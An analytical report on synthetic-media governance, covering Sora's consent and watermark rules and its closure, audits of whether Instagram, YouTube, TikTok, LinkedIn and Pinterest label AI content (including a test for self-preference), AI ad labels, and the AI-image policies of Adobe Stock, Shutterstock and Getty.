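OpenAI's rule for living people was strict from the start. To appear in other users' videos, a person had to record their face and voice in the app and choose who could use the resulting "cameo", later renamed a "character". They could withdraw permission and see every video that included them, even unpublished drafts. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI also promised to "take measures to block depictions of public figures" who had not signed up.

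The measures failed for Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*. Users made videos of him without his consent, and he took the matter to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, three agency groups, Cranston and OpenAI issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for "these unintentional generations" (SAG-AFTRA (2025)). OpenAI promised better safeguards but did not need to change its rule, as TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* shows. Two unnamed people told Lee and Masunaga that OpenAI had originally planned to include actors unless they opted out. OpenAI denied this, and its launch documents support the denial.

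Dead people had much less protection. Users made videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, and of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store. King's estate complained, and on 16 October the estate and OpenAI jointly announced that Sora would block videos of him (Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025)). OpenAI said representatives of other dead people could ask for the same (CP24 (2025)).

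This is still an opt-out, so it helps only those whose families or estates know about the videos and act. OpenAI defended allowing such videos by citing "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures. That is a serious argument for satire of politicians, as with YouTube's parody exception, but it applies poorly to videos of the comedian Robin Williams, whose daughter Zelda begged people to stop sending them to her.

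### Watermarks and photos of friends

At launch, OpenAI put a visible watermark and C2PA metadata on every video. Users of the app already knew the videos were synthetic, so the watermark mattered mostly when somebody moved a video to another service, where OpenAI had no control over it. Within a week of the launch, Altman acknowledged that people were "already finding ways to remove" the watermark, Creative Bloq reported. OpenAI had internal tools for tracing videos back to Sora, but the public could not rely on ChatGPT to do the same. In a later NewsGuard test, it failed to recognise Sora videos as AI-generated 92.5% of the time, according to The Decoder.

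OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), dated 23 March, shows that the company later relaxed two of its rules. Only "many" videos now carried a visible watermark, though all still had metadata. At launch, OpenAI had restricted uploads of realistic photos of people, but users could now upload photos of family and friends and turn them into videos after declaring that the people in them had consented.

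The second change weakened consent considerably. People in cameos had agreed by recording themselves, but for photos OpenAI relied on the word of the uploader, who might be a classmate bullying the person pictured. OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and always watermarked them when users shared them. The filters could stop a sexual video, but they couldn't detect whether the person shown in a harmless-looking one had agreed to appear.

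### Who could force a change

| Date | Pressure | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | Studios, agencies and press coverage | Announced a move towards opt-in for copyrighted characters |
| 16 October 2025 | King's estate | Blocked videos of King and let other estates request a block |
| 20 October 2025 | Cranston, his union and talent agencies | Promised to enforce its existing opt-in rule better |
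| By 23 March 2026 | None known | Allowed videos from photos of people and reduced visible watermarks |

OpenAI set its consent rule for living people before the launch, so not all of its restrictions were responses to pressure. But those it added later all followed complaints from people with lawyers, agents or famous names. In California, for example, heirs control the use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. The table includes no regulators, though fear of copyright suits probably influenced OpenAI in some of the ways a regulator might have.

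People without such rights had less success. In November, advocacy groups and academics were warning about the dangers of letting people make AI videos of almost anything (Fortune (2025)). But OpenAI's published account of how Sora filtered harmful content was word for word the same in March as at launch, and still did not mention false news. The filters themselves may have improved, since OpenAI said it updated them continually. Outsiders could have checked by repeating NewsGuard's 20 prompts every month.

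Researchers could also compare how quickly the company acts on complaints from people with and without agents. They could recruit consenting volunteers from both groups, generate similar unauthorised videos of them and time the response to each complaint. A large gap would show that influence affects enforcement, though the company might reasonably answer that complaints from agents are easier to verify.

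### The case for releasing first

Altman argues for fixing rules after release because some things can't be learned in advance. "Now that we have a product out we can do more than just theorize," he wrote, adding that OpenAI would make missteps and try to correct them quickly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he said society and technology have to evolve together. OpenAI had talked to many rights holders beforehand, but video turned out to affect them much more strongly than still images. A laboratory test could hardly have predicted how people would use the product. Altman reported that over 30% of active users were making videos in the first few days, many of them jokes for a few friends.

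A company that waits for perfect rules may also ban harmless things. Altman said more rights holders had approached him hoping to benefit than wanting to stay out, though he admitted his sample was biased. He predicted that within about a year they would complain that OpenAI did not use their characters enough. Disney's decision to license more than 200 characters for Sora gave this some support, but agreeing to negotiated terms is different from finding one's characters already in use.

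The argument is much weaker for harms that OpenAI could foresee. OpenAI knew studios would object to an opt-out, since it had invited them to opt out, and its earlier image generator had caused a dispute over pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It also did not need a public release to discover that people would make insulting videos of the dead. Limiting the app to invited users was sensible, but the videos still spread to other services within days. OpenAI gained the users and the information, while much of the harm fell on people who had never joined.

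Releasing first is therefore defensible when the harm is hard to predict, small and easy to undo, and when the company will correct it even for people who can't threaten to sue. A family can't recall a fake video once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a studio can recover money for a misused cartoon character.

### Why Sora closed

Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but by January downloads had fallen 45%, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March, one day after the date on its relaxed rules. The app and website shut on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set 24 September as the date when outside developers would lose access to the model.

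A spokesperson told Engadget that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would focus on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for the closure. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*, also attributes the closure to Sora's use of computing power. This fits the negative *v* in the threshold model. If a feed loses money on each video, its owner has little reason to protect any particular one, but the feed may not last long.

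The Disney deal ended with the app. Disney was to have taken a $1 billion stake in OpenAI, but no money changed hands. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, which are rights to buy shares, rather than a cash licence fee. In October OpenAI was negotiating to pass Sora to a start-up that makes tools for professional filmmakers, founded by the producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and Sujay Jaswa, a former finance chief of Dropbox. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026) reported that the two sides had not settled the terms. A professional tool would have no public feed for OpenAI to police.

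### Vibes and Meta's advertising business

Meta launched Vibes inside its Meta AI app a few days before Sora launched. Meta presented it as a place to make short AI videos, remix other people's and share the results on Instagram and Facebook. In *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, Dorn (2025) asked whether TikTok's format could work "when nearly everyone involved is a bot". The number of people who use Vibes and the form it took by December 2026 are unconfirmed.

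Meta has a way to earn money from AI video that OpenAI lacked. In October 2025 it announced that from 16 December, in most countries, it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who asks for a video about camping might then see ads for tents, so the request can be worth something to Meta even if nobody watches the video. This raises *v* for generating a video, but not necessarily for leaving it in the feed, because Meta has already learned about the user's interest before it decides whether to remove the video. A refused request could reveal the same interest, so the effect on Meta's filters may be small. To judge that effect, an outsider would need to know whether Meta also uses refused requests for advertising.

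Meta has since built more of its own generators, releasing two models in July 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*). *Meta AI's Muse Image is all about you* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the image model can draw on public Instagram profiles. OpenAI's launch rule required people to record themselves before others could put them in a video. A public Instagram profile is a weaker basis for letting strangers make new pictures of someone, because that person has only agreed to let them look at existing ones.

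## Testing whether platforms label AI content, including their own

When somebody reposts a Sora video on Instagram or YouTube, viewers depend on that platform to read the video's metadata and show a label. Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, unlike the Sora app, all carry output from rivals' generators as well as their own companies'. An outsider can therefore post files from several generators and see which ones get a label.

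### From the generator to the screen

An automatic label depends on several steps. The generator marks the file with metadata, an invisible watermark or both. A user saves the file and uploads it. The host's software looks for the mark and may also run a classifier on the picture or sound itself. The host then shows a label. Different parties usually run these steps, as Rijo (2026) notes in *AI disclosure label*, but a company that owns both the generator and the host controls all of them except the user's.

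AI generators sometimes leave out the metadata that hosts look for. Indicator reported that in March 2026, Meta AI's website did not seem to add C2PA metadata to its images and videos, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the group behind that standard. Meta instead used a simpler tag defined by the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

Users can unintentionally remove the metadata that marks a video as AI-generated. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) found that saving an AI video to a laptop before uploading it to another platform stripped out the metadata.

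Hosts also look for different marks. According to IPTC (2026), Instagram seemed to read the simple tag but not C2PA, while LinkedIn read C2PA but not the tag. Pinterest read both, but its software could not handle the more complex form of C2PA Google used. An image from Meta AI could therefore get a label on Pinterest and none on LinkedIn, even if nobody at LinkedIn had decided anything about Meta.

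Even a host that reads the mark may not tell viewers. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use the data internally without displaying it. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) found that Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in a post's description, one or two clicks away. They also downloaded their test posts and found that the platforms had removed most of the original metadata, so copies reposted elsewhere would lack it. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's detectors read did survive.

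Small failures at each step compound. If four steps each worked 90% of the time, independently of each other, only about 66% of AI posts would be labeled (0.9⁴).

### Indicator's two audits

For its first audit, published in October 2025, Indicator spent three weeks posting 516 AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with images, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own tools. TikTok labelled videos made with its in-app tool but no other AI videos.

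Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record. Speaking on background, they did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond.

For the second audit, in March 2026, Mantzarlis made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms. Every platform except Instagram had improved, and Google was adding C2PA metadata more consistently. The overall rates below come from Indicator, and most of the breakdown by generator comes from IPTC. A question mark indicates an unconfirmed rate.

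| Platform | Share labelled | OpenAI's output | Google's output | Meta AI's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All | All | None |
| Pinterest | 67% | All | None | Labelled |
| YouTube | About 50% | All | ? | None |
| TikTok | About a third | ? | ? | None |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | ? | ? | Some |

Instagram's rate was 14% (15 of 105), with a 95% interval of about 9% to 22%. The interval uses Wilson's method, which suits small percentages better than the usual two standard deviations each way. Even the upper end is well below TikTok's rate of about a third, so chance is unlikely to explain why Instagram came last.

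The interval assumes that the posts were independent of each other, but they were not. Whether a file got a label depended on how Mantzarlis had made it, which device he uploaded it from and which platform he used. If a host cannot read a certain generator's metadata, it will miss every image from that generator, whether there is one or 35. The interval is therefore a fair guide to how Instagram would have treated more files of the same kinds, but a poor guide to how it would have treated files from a fourth generator.

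### A test for self-preference

A label is a burden on a post if it costs views or trust. Self-preference in labelling would therefore mean that a company's own output escapes labels more often than a rival's. Comparing the two on the company's own platform is not enough, because one generator's files may simply be easier to recognise. The remedy is to post the same files on a neutral platform as well and subtract the difference found there:

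*S* = (rival's rate − own rate, on the company's platform) − (rival's rate − own rate, on the neutral platform)

Suppose a company's platform labels 70% of videos made with a rival's AI tool and 40% of those made with its own. A neutral platform labels 70% of the rival tool's videos and 60% of the company tool's. The gap is 30 points on the company's platform and 10 on the neutral one, so *S*, the difference between the gaps, is 20 points. A positive *S* suggests that the company is lenient towards its own tool, and a negative *S* suggests that it is stricter.

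A company can recognise its own output more easily than other companies' output, so even a fair company should often score below zero. A score near zero is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than it looks.

The test needs many posts because it compares four labelling rates, each with its own random error. With *n* posts behind each rate, the 95% margin of error on *S* can be as wide as 196/√*n* points. A hundred posts per rate, or 400 in all, give a margin of up to 20 points, and halving that takes 1,600 posts in all. The researcher should use the same prompts for both generators, upload from the same devices and spread the posts over several accounts. Stripping the metadata from half the files also helps to show why a host fails to label them. If it misses its own files with the metadata intact, it has failed to read a mark it already knows about. If it misses the stripped files, its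 classifier could be weak.

### What the published figures show

Indicator's March audit comes close to this design, with LinkedIn and Pinterest as the neutral platforms. LinkedIn is not entirely neutral, since Microsoft, an OpenAI partner, owns it.

Two of the rates have to be estimated. LinkedIn's and Pinterest's scores of 67% suggest that each generator supplied about a third of the files. If so, YouTube's 50% consists of all of OpenAI's third, none of Meta's and about half of Google's. Instagram did not seem to read C2PA, which OpenAI and Google both use, so its 15 labels probably all went to Meta's 35 or so images, a rate of 43%. With OpenAI as the rival, the test gives:

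| Company | Own platform: own / OpenAI | LinkedIn: own / OpenAI | Pinterest: own / OpenAI | *S* with LinkedIn | *S* with Pinterest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, on YouTube | 50% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 100% | +50 | −50 |
| Meta, on Instagram | 43% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% | −143 | −43 |

Google's result depends on which neutral platform is used for comparison. YouTube looks lenient towards Google's own output when compared with LinkedIn, but strict when compared with Pinterest. This is probably because Google and OpenAI used different versions of C2PA, which some hosts could read and others could not. A researcher who had used only LinkedIn could have mistaken a difference in file formats for self-preference.

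Meta's result is negative both times, so Instagram was stricter with Meta's images than with OpenAI's. The difference is also mostly due to formats, since Instagram looked for the tag that Meta's own tool writes. But Instagram missed more than half of Meta's images, which Pinterest recognised from the same tag.

Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test with more generators on 21 September 2026. They asked ten tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street, which gave them 17 files. They posted these on Instagram, TikTok and X, and eight of the videos on YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Sorting their results by who owns the generator gives:

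| Generator | On its owner's platform | On the other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Grok (X) | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| CapCut (TikTok's owner, ByteDance) | 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Meta AI | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Six tools from companies that own none of the four platforms | – | 16 of 35 |

The platforms labelled all six uploads from their own companies' tools but only 30 of the other 53 (57%). Other companies' platforms also labelled 14 of 18 uploads (78%) from the same four generators, so much of the platforms' apparent strictness towards their own output comes from how recognisable those generators' files are. All four misses were on other companies' platforms, but chance alone would produce that pattern 29% of the time. Six successes don't rule out leniency either, because a company that labelled only 61% of its own output would still get six out of six about once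 in 20 tries.

YouTube's written rules also suggest that it doesn't favour its own AI tools. Since May 2026 it has automatically labelled videos in which it detects significant photorealistic AI use. Creators who disagree can change the label, except on videos made with YouTube's own tools, such as Veo, or on files whose C2PA metadata marks them as fully AI-generated (YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026)). The test video from the Chinese generator Kling had no C2PA metadata, so its creator could have removed a label that would be permanent on a Veo video.

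These results fit neglect better than self-preference. In October 2025 Google and Meta were failing to label content from their own AI tools, which they could most easily have recognised, and Instagram did no better with content from rivals' tools. Instagram's labelling rate then rose from 14% in March to 82% (14 of 17) in September. The samples differ, but the 95% interval for the later figure is 59% to 94%, so a real improvement is very likely. It came around the time that new labelling duties took effect in the EU and California, so Meta's earlier problem was probably a lack of incentive more than a lack of ability. Brendan Quinn, who runs the IPTC, had made the same complaint in March, telling Indicator that platforms "simply need the will to prioritize it".

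### Can the companies recognise their own output?

An outsider running the self-preference test on existing online posts has to know which tool made each one. Some generator companies now offer public detectors for this. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and the maker of Grok. Seven did not appear to have one. In 243 tests of the available detectors, only one detector recognised every image from its own company's generator.

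Editing explains some of the misses. Reuters found in July that Meta's detector failed on some of Meta's own images after they were cropped, according to the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026). Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that its watermark survives common edits but may not survive heavy cropping. Chatbots can't replace dedicated detectors. In a New York Times test, ChatGPT failed to recognise a fake image it had just made (The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026)).

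OpenAI adopted Google's SynthID watermark in 2026, but the two companies do not yet share a detector. The fact-checking site Lead Stories (2026) reported in July that Gemini still recognised only content from Google's tools, and anyone checking a ChatGPT image had to use OpenAI's separate website. A researcher who wants to sort a thousand posts by generator must therefore run each one through several detectors, and a post that none of them flags may still be AI-generated.

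### How accurate labels are on ordinary posts

Test uploads show how a host treats files of known origin, but researchers have to judge the origin of ordinary posts by eye. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026, using search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. They examined 500 by hand. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the posts the researchers judged to be deepfakes, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

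The study uses a broad definition of a deepfake, based on European Commission guidelines. It covers any realistic fake that could pass for a real recording, including a street scene with no identifiable person. Some of the coding decisions must also be wrong, since pairs of coders disagreed on between 2% and 21% of posts, depending on the question, before they settled their differences.

Platforms leave some AI content unlabelled and label other content unnecessarily. In *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms*, Kuipers (2025) studied more than 12,000 videos with AI-related hashtags. Many TikTok videos that needed a label under TikTok's own rules had none, while YouTube often labelled videos that its rules did not cover. In May 2024, Meta's first "Made with AI" label appeared on genuine photographs that had been retouched with tools such as Adobe's Generative Fill. Photographers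 complained, and in July Meta changed the wording to "AI info", as Rijo recounts.

Creators, rather than platforms, apply many of the labels. AI Forensics found that creators had applied all but one of the labels on the TikTok videos it examined (*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025)). TikTok had told EU regulators that it labelled more than 4 million AI videos in a year. Both can be true, because 4 million may be a tiny share of the AI videos on TikTok.

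Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports even larger totals, but it also doesn't estimate how much AI content had no label. In 29 days of October 2024, people on Instagram saw Meta's AI label more than a trillion times, on over 330 million pieces of content. They clicked or otherwise acted on the labels about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views. A host that moves information about AI into a menu or an expandable description can expect very few people to find it.

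### What a label does to views

If labels drive viewers away, creators have a motive to hide their use of AI, and hosts have a motive to look less hard for it. Most experiments find that labels affect what people believe but have little effect on their behaviour. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels made people think content was less accurate but had limited other effects. In an experiment from *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), all ten label designs persuaded participants that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much they engaged with it.

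Other results suggest that labelling has drawbacks, including for creators. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI lost some of their audience's trust, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which engagement with labelled content fell. They also cite evidence that labels can make people more willing to believe misleading AI content that has no label, so labelling only some AI content may itself do harm.

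Data from real feeds do not show a clear penalty for labelling. AI Forensics found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos on TikTok. Kuipers found that labelled TikTok videos had a higher median view count. Neither result proves that labels are harmless, because creators mostly decide whether to label. If professional creators follow labelling rules more often and also attract more viewers, labelled videos will do well even if the label reduces their views. A platform could settle the question by showing the same video with a label to half its viewers and without one to the rest.

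YouTube says a label alone does not affect a video's recommendations or earnings, and Instagram says labelling does not reduce a post's visibility. A host that also owns a generator could still lose users of that generator, because creators may prefer a rival's tool if its output is less likely to be labelled.

On 2 December 2026, Meta gave creators a stronger reason to label AI content. Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI images, video and audio that it detects and that creators have not disclosed (Sunnetci (2026), *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). As recently as August, it did not require creators to label images. Facebook introduced the same restriction, and creators who repeatedly fail to label can lose reach across their whole profile or Page (Hutchinson (2026), *Facebook expands AI disclosures*).

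Whether this works depends on how often Instagram detects unlabelled AI content. Suppose a label reduces a post's views by 5%, and losing recommendations reduces them by 50%. Hiding the AI then gains views on average only if the chance of detection is below 10%, because a 10% chance of losing 50% is an average loss of 5%. Instagram's labelling rate in March, 14%, would have been just high enough to remove that gain. The penalty may be smaller in practice, because creators who are caught can add the label and become eligible for recommendations again.

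Stricter enforcement could also affect more people who did not use AI, a risk that Hutchinson (2026) raises in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*. Those people can ask for a review. Meta could show whether the reviews work by publishing how many requests it receives, how many succeed and how long decisions take. The time matters because most posts get their views early.

X was the only one of the four platforms in the September study that did not require creators to label AI content, and it did not explain how it detected such content. In November it began testing an automated system to detect and tag AI posts (Hutchinson (2026), *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*).

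### Automatic labels in ads

Meta and Google both extended their ad labels in 2026, even though they could lose sales if labels put advertisers off. Meta first labelled ads made or significantly edited with its own tools. Since 1 June it has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram and labelled AI-generated images and video, including those made with other companies' tools, and advertisers cannot opt out (Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*).

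Meta's AI labels may miss some ads even though advertisers can't opt out of them. According to Billo's *Platform AI labeling in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that sells creator-made videos to brands, Meta recognises other companies' AI content through C2PA metadata. If Meta has no other method, an advertiser could avoid the label by removing the metadata, which can also be lost by accident. For ads made with Meta's own tools, the label appears in the "About this ad" section, according to the guide, and few people are likely to see it there.

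Google relies more on advertisers. In July 2026 it introduced a setting in its advertising products where advertisers state whether an ad contains AI material. On 9 July it added a panel called "How this ad was made", which appears only on ads with AI-created or AI-edited material. Indicator noted that viewers have to open the three-dot menu to find it.

According to Rijo, Google automatically flags anything made with its generative ad tools and adds SynthID and C2PA marks, regardless of what the advertiser declares. An advertiser who wants to hide the use of AI is therefore more likely to succeed with a rival's tool, especially one that leaves no mark. This is the opposite of self-preference, although a disclosure inside a menu places little burden on Google and its advertisers.

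An outsider could test both systems by buying small, harmless ads, some made with the company's own tool and some with a rival's, without declaring that any of them are AI-generated. Half of the ads should have no metadata. Horwitz's test ads on Meta in 2025 showed that such purchases are practical. The researcher should record separately whether each ad got a label and how many clicks it took to see the label.

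## Comparing companies with different stakes: stock libraries, music services and Snapchat

Matched posts show how a company treats different generators under its existing rules, but not why it chose those rules. Comparing companies can help explain the choice. If owning a generator makes a company lenient towards synthetic media, companies that own one should have looser rules than companies that don't. Stock image libraries are a good first case because Adobe, Shutterstock and Getty Images all sell a generator but disagree about accepting AI images from other people.

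### Three stock libraries and their rules

A stock library licenses ready-made photographs, illustrations and videos to advertisers, publishers and designers. Outside contributors supply many of the pictures and receive a royalty when a customer licenses one. The library decides what they may submit, so it polices synthetic media much as a social platform does.

| | Adobe Stock | Shutterstock | Getty Images |
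|---|---|---|---|
| Sells a generator | Yes, Firefly | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts AI images from contributors | Yes, if labelled | No | No (2023) |
| Adds its own generator's images to the library | Only if a contributor submits them | Yes (2024) | ? |
| Pays contributors for training | Yearly bonus at Adobe's discretion | 20% of data revenue on average (2024) | ? |
| Lets contributors refuse training | No | Yes | ? |

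Under Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, contributors must tick a box for anything they made with a generator. An edited photo needs the label if AI added a new person or recoloured the main subject, but not if it only extended the background. Contributors may not use the names of artists or fictional characters in their prompts, and they need a signed release to depict an identifiable person. According to Adobe's *Generative AI FAQ*, AI content earns the same royalties as other content. Adobe says its policy "puts the power of these tools in the hands of artists".

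Adobe also has a commercial reason to accept AI images. Contributors can submit pictures they made with Firefly, so a ban would exclude the output of Adobe's own product.

Shutterstock refuses all AI images from contributors, and its video marketplace, Pond5, has the same ban. Getty announced its ban in 2022. All three companies sell a generator, but only one has the lenient rule.

Written rules are an imperfect guide to what a library sells. In May 2026 a contributor complained on Adobe's forum that Adobe Stock had accepted only about one of nearly 100 AI videos (*AI-generated stock videos are being rejected almost 100% of the time*). The same week, jackthegiantkiller (2026) reported that a client had bought Firefly footage from Shutterstock despite its ban (*User with Adobe AI generated footage is cross selling to Shutterstock*). These are single complaints, but they show why an outsider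 should submit test files as well as read the policies.

### How rivals' images got into Firefly

Adobe says it trained the first commercial version of Firefly on Adobe Stock images, openly licensed work and material whose copyright had expired. It advertised Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to generators such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the web. Bloomberg Government's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (April 2024) reported that Adobe had also trained Firefly on images generated by those rivals, and had never made this clear in its many presentations about the training data.

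AI-generated images from Adobe Stock made up about 5% of Firefly's training data, according to The Decoder. Adobe accepted these images into its stock library and trained Firefly on that library, so work that Midjourney had trained on without a licence could indirectly influence Firefly.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024) reports that Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, thought training on those images probably did not make Firefly less safe for commercial use, but did undermine the idea that it differed from its competitors. Adobe could easily use its labels to leave AI images out of later training. It has not done so entirely, since it counted "generative AI content" among the material it considered for training between June 2025 and June 2026.

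Adobe paid contributors a bonus for that material on 17 September 2026, the fourth in four years. The amount depends on what each person had in the library and how often customers licensed it, but Adobe does not state a rate. It temporarily cut the minimum payout for recipients from $25 to $1, which suggests that some bonuses were very small. Shibu pointed out in *Adobe's Firefly Image Generator Was Partially Trained on AI Images From Midjourney* that people who had submitted AI images also received bonuses. Someone who made pictures with Midjourney could therefore earn money for helping to train Firefly, while the artists whose work Midjourney was trained on got nothing unless they also had work in Adobe Stock.

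Shutterstock's terms for training are clearer. It licenses collections of images to AI developers and shares an average of 20% of the revenue with the contributors whose work is included. Contributors have been able to keep their work out of future collections since January 2023, but only about 1% had done so by 2024, according to Shutterstock. As with YouTube's likeness tool, low use could mean that people are content or that they don't know about the option.

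The sums seem to be small here too. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) describes an estimate by Kneschke, who found a median payment of $0.0069 per image and multiplied it by the 615 million images in the library to get $4.24 million. At that rate, a photographer with 1,000 pictures would receive $6.90. The total is less reliable than the rate. It assumes that Shutterstock paid for every image, and a few well-paid images could raise the average far above the median.

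### Do the stated reasons fit the bans?

Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates* gives two reasons for the company's ban on AI images. Contributors must prove that they own what they upload, and Shutterstock thinks no individual can own an AI image because the model draws on the work of many artists. Shutterstock also can't tell which model made most AI images, so it can't ensure that the artists whose work the model used were paid. It concedes that banning AI images while selling a generator "may seem contradictory".

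The argument about ownership is hard to reconcile with Shutterstock's own practice. A picture from its generator has no individual owner either, yet in April 2024 Shutterstock was adding such pictures to its library for other customers to license. The company could reply that it knows the terms on which its partners supply the models, while it would have to take a contributor's word. That is a real difference in proof, but it doesn't affect whether anyone can own an AI image.

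The argument about payment is better. Shutterstock says it trains its models only on properly licensed content and requires the same of its partners. But this would justify a narrower rule, under which contributors could submit images from any generator whose maker proves that it licensed its training data. Signed C2PA metadata could show which generator made the file. In June, Shutterstock (2026) also announced a platform that gives customers "leading generative AI models", which it did not name, and automatically picks one for each prompt. If any of those models were trained on unlicensed work, Shutterstock would be selling the kind of images it refuses to accept from contributors.

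Getty gave copyright as its reason from the start. Creative Bloq's *Getty bans AI-generated images* quotes Getty's concern about "open questions with respect to the copyright of outputs from these models" and about rights in the pictures used for training. Getty didn't launch its own generator until September 2023, a year after the ban, so protecting that product is a poor explanation for the original decision.

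The extension of the ban looks more self-interested. Getty emailed contributors in the same month as the launch to say that the ban included Firefly images, according to PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* (2023). Adobe was promoting Firefly as commercially safe, and Getty Images similarly advertises tools trained on "permissioned content", with indemnification for customers. The later discovery of Midjourney images in Firefly's training data gave Getty's caution some support, but it came seven months after the email, so it can't have been the reason for extending the ban.

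Adobe faced the same uncertainty about copyright and chose to put the risk on contributors, who must guarantee that they hold the necessary rights. Shutterstock and Getty therefore had a respectable legal reason for a ban, but the law did not require one.

### When a company removes too much

A company that sells a generator may be too strict with other people's synthetic media, because removing a rival's product can send customers to its own. Shutterstock could gain this way, since it refuses contributors' AI images but sells AI images itself. The Verge's *Shutterstock will start selling AI-generated stock imagery with help from OpenAI* (2022) reported the plan to sell them.

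The threshold model can include this effect. Let *d* be the extra income that a company gets from its own product when it removes a competing item. As before, *v* is the revenue from leaving the item up, *f* the cost of a wrong removal and *c* the company's cost for a missed violation. The company's rule becomes:

remove if *p* > (*v* + *f* − *d*) / (*c* + *f*)

With *v* = 1, *f* = 1 and *c* = 4, the threshold falls as *d* rises:

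| Income diverted to the company's own product (*d*) | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 / 5 = 40% |
| 1 | 1 / 5 = 20% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 / 5 = 10% |
| 2 | 0 / 5 = 0% |

The best threshold for society is still 20%, as in the earlier example, because a diverted sale only moves money from one company to another. At *d* = 1.5, the company removes items that are only 11% likely to break the rules, and at *d* = 2 it removes almost everything. A conflict of interest can thus lead a company to remove too much as well as too little, and someone who looks only for harmful posts left up will miss the acceptable ones taken down.

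The best evidence on the size of *d* for stock libraries is the CMA's *Anticipated acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026), a report by the UK's competition regulator on their planned merger. The CMA found that both companies earned only a small share of their revenue from generators. In its survey of their British customers, 44% had used Adobe's AI tools in the past year, 17% had used Shutterstock's and 1% had used Getty's. A customer who couldn't find an AI image at Getty would therefore be unlikely to make one with Getty's tool, so *d* is probably small.

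Getty and Shutterstock may have given up little by refusing AI images, too. An unnamed competitor told the CMA that AI items made up about 70% of its library but only 9–10% of downloads. If the share of downloads was 9.5%, customers downloaded the average non-AI item about 22 times as often as the average AI item ((90.5 / 30) / (9.5 / 70)). A library could ban AI images simply to keep its search results useful.

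Both companies also license images to AI developers as training data. The CMA called this a material source of revenue, though a relatively small one for Getty. Models can get worse when trained on AI output, so a library of human-made work may be worth more to these buyers. That would be a stronger commercial motive than protecting a little-used generator. But neither company gives it as a reason, and Adobe's willingness to train on AI images suggests that a moderate number of them does not ruin a collection.

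### What the merger changed

Getty agreed to buy Shutterstock in January 2025. In May 2026 the CMA said the deal could go ahead if Shutterstock sold its editorial business, which supplies pictures of news, sport and celebrities. Getty called off the merger in July, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans* (2026), so the two companies still set their own rules for contributors.

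The investigation still helps in judging over-enforcement. The CMA had no concerns about competition in stock images, because customers could turn to Adobe, the design platform Canva and, increasingly, the large AI companies. Customers who want AI images can get them from any of these, so Shutterstock's ban can't keep rival generators out of the market. The same ban would do more damage on a service that creators can't easily replace, such as YouTube.

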